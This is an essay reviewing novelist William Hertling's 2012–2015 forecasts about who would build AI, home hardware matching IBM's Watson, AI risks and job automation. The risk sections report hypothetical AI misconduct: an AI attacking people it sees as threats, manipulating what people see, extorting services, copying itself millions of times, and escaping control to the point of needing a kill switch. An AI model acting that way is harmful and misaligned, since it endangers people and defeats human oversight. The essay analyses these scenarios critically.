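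## Who would build it, how it would arrive and what could go wrong

On March 13, 2012, Hertling, Daniel Wilson and Chris Robson debated the Singularity on a panel in Austin. Hertling (2012) had advertised the panel as "Wall-E or Terminator", after films about a lovable robot and a murderous one. The speakers disagreed about who could build advanced AI and how much warning everyone else would get.

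Wilson, who has a doctorate in robotics, expected plenty of warning. He pointed to Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* a year earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times, he saw it as the product of many separate research efforts, each of which had solved one problem. If progress kept coming piece by piece, people would have time to deal with surprises. But he didn't conclude that the technology was safe, and he told the audience that its builders could never prepare for every possibility.

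Hertling replied that chips were improving so quickly that far fewer of them would soon be needed to do what Watson did. He said that with free AI software also available, hobbyists would join scientists in solving the remaining problems. His reply explains who would build AI but only partly answers Wilson's point about warning, because thousands of hobbyists might speed up the work and still advance in small steps.

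Robson imagined a program that bet against airline shares and then used viruses to crash planes. His scenario did not require human-level AI. Automated trading programs already existed, and so did Stuxnet, a computer virus that had attacked Iranian centrifuges.

Wilson was wrong that AI's abilities would arrive separately. Large language models got better at translation, programming and legal exams all at once, from the same training. Wilson was partly right that there would be warning, because the models improved over years of public releases, which gave people a chance to watch and react.

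### Britannica, Wikipedia and drones

Hertling returned to the argument a month later in *IEEE Spectrum*. *The Future of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Is Open* begins with the panel's roboticist, almost certainly Wilson, arguing that AI is so difficult that only very clever people working on obscure mathematics can advance it. Hertling replied that the people at Encyclopedia Britannica had probably also expected their business to stay the same, until Wikipedia's volunteers outdid the experts.

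The comparison with an encyclopedia is limited because nobody can improve a large AI model one small piece at a time. A volunteer can correct one sentence of an encyclopedia for free, and other readers can see right away whether it is better. Training an AI model adjusts all of its parts together, and the computers doing it have to exchange data constantly.

His evidence from drones is better. A drone autopilot had once cost $20,000 and taken skilled researchers in a laboratory to build. By 2012, Hertling wrote, part-time hobbyists were producing one for $500. His main example was DIY Drones, an online community started by Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*. By March 2013 the group's autopilot sold for $129, according to Robohub's *Chris Anderson, Marc Raibert and Steven Cousins at Engadget Expand Event* (2013). Anderson credited smartphone makers, who had driven down the price of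 the parts that a small drone needs. That supports Hertling's belief that hardware comes first, but it also means that the hobbyists depended on very large companies.

What happened later was less encouraging. *The Ups and Downs of a Drone Startup* (Anderson, 2018) looks back on 3D Robotics, the company that grew out of the community. It started with a $500 check to a teenager in Tijuana, who set up a drone factory in a garage. For a while its drones flooded the American market, but then Chinese competitors beat the US drone makers. The biggest of these competitors, DJI, keeps most of its software proprietary. The hobbyists' software has lasted better, and Ukraine used it in June 2025 to fly drones at Russian bombers. The amateurs invented something important, but a conventional company won most of the customers.

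Hertling had already addressed the question of money in the closing passage of his article, which DIY Drones reprinted. He wrote that openness could be profitable and gave the example of Red Hat, a distributor of free software then worth $11 billion. IBM bought it for $34 billion in 2019. He also counted the iPhone as a success for open platforms, though Apple decides which apps its store will carry.

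### Watson at home

In his June essay, Hertling predicted that personal computers would match Watson, which had 2,880 processor cores and $3 million worth of hardware, in about 2025. Hundreds of thousands of hobbyists would then contribute to an open-source equivalent, and "AI will really take off." As evidence of interest, he mentioned that more than 100,000 people had registered for Stanford's free online course on AI. Only roughly 23,000 finished it, but they would still outnumber the staff of any laboratory.

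His own trend gives a slightly later date. The Core i7 3960X in his spreadsheet has six cores, so Watson had 480 times as many. If all cores are equally fast, growth of 47% a year closes that gap after 16 years, in 2027.

Ordinary processors never came close to matching Watson. A top desktop chip in 2025 had 16 cores. The largest workstation chip had 96, and each would have had to be 30 times as fast as one of Watson's cores. But Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming graphics card from 2022, performs about 83 trillion calculations per second, compared with about 80 trillion for Watson. The card's arithmetic is less precise, which matters little for AI. By this measure, Hertling's date was three years too late.

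But nobody could have run Watson on that card. Watson had about 16 terabytes of memory, more than 600 times as much as the card, because it searched a huge library of text and disks were too slow. Language models don't need that much memory because they store much of what they learn in a far smaller file, and one that fits on a gaming card can answer a great many quiz questions. Hertling was roughly right about when people would have something like Watson at home, but better software made it possible, and he had deliberately left software out of his calculations.

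He was less accurate about who would build it. In 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run models that are some months behind, but companies trained those too, and most of the best ones come from China. The companies usually don't release the training data, so enthusiasts can run and modify a model but can't rebuild it.

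Hobbyists have been good at that second stage. In March 2023, two weeks after Meta released its Llama models to researchers, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that ran them on an ordinary laptop. Many people then built on it, much as Hertling had imagined.

The first stage costs too much for hobbyists. Volunteers could try to pool their machines, and the startup Prime Intellect showed in late 2024 that training can be spread over several continents. Its model, INTELLECT-1, took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 that would occupy a single H100 graphics processor for millennia. The training also ran on data-center chips, up to 112 H100s, rather than on home computers.

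Hertling may well be right that an invention becomes inevitable once the hardware for it is widespread. But a few rich companies had the hardware for language models long before hobbyists did, and they built the models without waiting for it to spread. A forecaster who considers only home computers will tend to predict that such inventions will arrive later than they do.

### Could AI appear without anyone noticing?

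In Hertling's first novel, subtitled *The Singularity Is Closer Than It Appears*, a company accidentally creates an AI while trying to improve email. In the second, criminals force a young man to write a computer virus. He bases it on biology, and again the result is unintended, as the virus evolves into something nobody planned.

The email story has some logic to it, because software that makes messages more persuasive has to predict how a reader will react, and so needs some model of what the reader wants and believes. Psychologists call the ability to form such a model "theory of mind". Hertling discussed its importance for AI in his first podcast interview, according to Danaylov's summary. In a guest post on Hertling's blog, the novelist David Walton described the book as one proposal for how a machine might become conscious.

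Outside the novels, the case is thin. Danaylov asked whether the Singularity was more likely to begin in a hacker's garage or a military lab, and whether to expect a hard takeoff, in which an AI makes itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or months. The summary lists these questions without Hertling's answers, but in November 2014 he wrote that a hard takeoff was unlikely. He came closest to discussing unnoticed AI in his post on Elon Musk, where he remarked that a financial meltdown can happen in seconds, so people would know about it only afterwards. He added that programmers already didn't understand their own code and that AI was often even harder to understand.

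Those remarks concern people who know they are running software but find out too late what it has done. The idea that a human-level AI could exist without anyone knowing is a much stronger claim, and the cost of training makes it less plausible, because a company that spends heavily on a model will test what it can do. This objection will be much weaker if human-level AI ever runs on a cheap home computer, which may be why the idea appealed to Hertling, who expected hobbyists to build such an AI.

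In the weaker version, a company knows which model it has built but not what the model can do. This has already happened. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and its researchers then discovered that the model could also translate and do simple arithmetic.

### What Hertling worried about in 2014

In October 2014, Elon Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon that the summoner wrongly expects to control. Many people ridiculed him. Hertling published a defense of Musk over the weekend of November 1–2, according to Feld (2014), which linked to it.

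Hertling wrote that danger was possible without being certain, and that he did not expect armed robots, "despite the fiction I write". He listed five ways things could go wrong:

- An accident, such as a bug that shuts down the power grid.
- A side effect of a goal. A mining robot might dig up the foundations of buildings because nobody told it to leave them alone.
- Complex interactions between systems, as when trading software had nearly brought down the financial markets a few years before.
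- A deliberate decision by an AI that considers people a threat, or is simply angry.
- Terrorism by people using technology that AI had made possible.

Hertling noted that accidents and bad interactions had already happened, and that neither requires human-level intelligence. He thought AI was different because of its speed and scale. A bad medical program installed in every hospital could harm hundreds of thousands of patients, compared with the few dozen harmed by a bad doctor.

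The market scare he meant was presumably the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The trading programs were simple by today's standards, so this is decent evidence for his claim that software need not be intelligent to be dangerous. The recovery began after an exchange's computers automatically paused trading in one key contract for five seconds, which shows that engineers can build safeguards that work as fast as the software, even when it fails faster than people can react.

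Hertling hoped AI would bring better medicine, less work and a healthier planet, so he did not want to stop AI research. He wanted more of the effort to go into reducing the risks.

Later that month, after discussing the subject at the Defrag conference, Hertling wrote a second, more careful post. He had noticed that when he questioned people who said AI posed no risk, they were often denying only that a superintelligence built from existing technology would wipe out humanity with robots, as Skynet tries to do in the *Terminator* films. Someone can reject that scenario and still have plenty to worry about, so he examined each part of the claim separately.

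Hertling began with the risk of extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. The Second World War, which Hertling says killed about 4% of the world's people, was horrific even though it fell far short of that definition.

Hertling argued that even without a hard takeoff, an AI with only human creativity and drive could do far more than a person. It could fly every airplane at once, trip every circuit breaker, and copy itself millions of times in a day.

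These comparisons assume that somebody has connected the AI to all the airplanes and circuit breakers, or that it can break into them. Hertling doesn't say how it would get access. His argument is strongest for software that people deliberately install everywhere, like his medical program. It is weaker for the power grid, where operators use many different systems and keep some controls manual.

He considered robot war one possibility among many. An AI might instead manipulate people by controlling the information they see, extort services from them or kill particular people who threatened it. He took manipulation seriously because he thought losing free will would be "pretty bad too." But he found most of these deliberate attacks silly or unlikely compared with unintended failures. He asked what would happen if homes lost their heating one winter, if driverless trucks stopped and a city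 ran out of its three-day supply of food, or if the computers that ran the water pumps stopped.

Two events support Hertling's view that ordinary failures of shared systems can do great harm. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas knocked out power to more than four million homes, and the state counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold. Frozen equipment and poor planning caused the outages, with no AI involved. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Most services came back within days in both cases, however, and Hertling's worst outcomes require much longer failures.

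Finally, he criticized the argument that nobody needs to discuss the risk until strong AI exists, comparing it to building asteroid defenses only after seeing an asteroid headed for Earth.

The most doubtful part of the post is his conclusion that extinction by superintelligent robots was hardly worth talking about compared with more likely dangers. He gave no probabilities, and even if he ranked the dangers correctly, an unlikely disaster can deserve more attention than a likely one if it would kill everybody. His asteroid comparison supports this point, because he thought people should prepare for a large strike even though one is very unlikely in any given century.

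### The survey

Hertling wanted to know whether the public shared his concerns, so he followed the second post with nine questions on the risks, the benefits and how AI would develop. He asked readers to share the survey on Twitter and Facebook. Calum, the reader who had found the questions ambiguous, also wanted an answer option between "very unlikely" and "very likely". Hertling does not seem to have published any results. They would have been hard to interpret, since most respondents followed him or his friends online.

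### From robot uprisings to lost jobs

In Austin, Hertling had joked about fleeing to the hills and suggested that machines might strike first because people are so warlike. The Los Angeles Times noted that his fiction was more hopeful, since his machines decide they need people to keep the power on. By the end of 2014 he was mostly concerned about accidents. In his second podcast interview, posted in March 2015, he discussed an internet kill switch as a way to limit the danger, according to Danaylov. It might stop a runaway AI, but it would also cause some of the outages he had warned about.

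That spring he discussed unemployment. The truck maker Freightliner had unveiled a prototype that could drive itself on Nevada highways in daylight and good weather. Hertling cited an estimate that six million people drove for a living, including taxi, bus and delivery drivers, and predicted that "virtually all" of those jobs would disappear within ten to fifteen years, which means between 2025 and 2030.

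The forecast is going badly. Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in the spring of 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2015 and about 2.1 million in 2024. Nearly all of those jobs would have to vanish in the next four years for Hertling to be right. He also departed from his usual method here by giving a date without naming the hardware that driverless trucks would need.

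He also disagreed with a National Public Radio guide that gave airline pilots an 18% chance of being automated. He put the chance at 50% or more. He argued that autopilots already did most of the flying, that automation had already removed the flight engineer from the cockpit, and that going from two pilots to one would eliminate half of the remaining jobs. But the share of jobs lost if airlines moved to one pilot is different from the chance that they will, which he didn't estimate. Airliners still fly with two pilots, largely to handle the rare emergency that the autopilot can't.

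For database administrators, he raised NPR's 3% to at least 80%, arguing that programmers with modern tools could do most of the work themselves. He also objected to the 0.4% figure for physicians, saying that Watson was already better at diagnosis. Watson's medical products later disappointed hospitals, and IBM sold much of that business in 2022. He had a stronger argument when he asked why middle school teachers should face a 17% chance and other schoolteachers 1% or less.

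By 2018, Hertling had stopped trying to blog about every development that resembled his novels. Two of those he did pick had little to do with robots: a Google assistant that could phone people and pass for human, and Facebook's influence over whole nations.

Hertling's posts since his return, from late 2022 or after, were still the newest on his home page in August 2026. They are mainly about loneliness and social media, and give no new date for human-level AI. His one comment on language models is that they have shown "just how little we actually can trust". This resembles the fear of manipulation he described in 2014 and the plot of *Avogadro Corp*.
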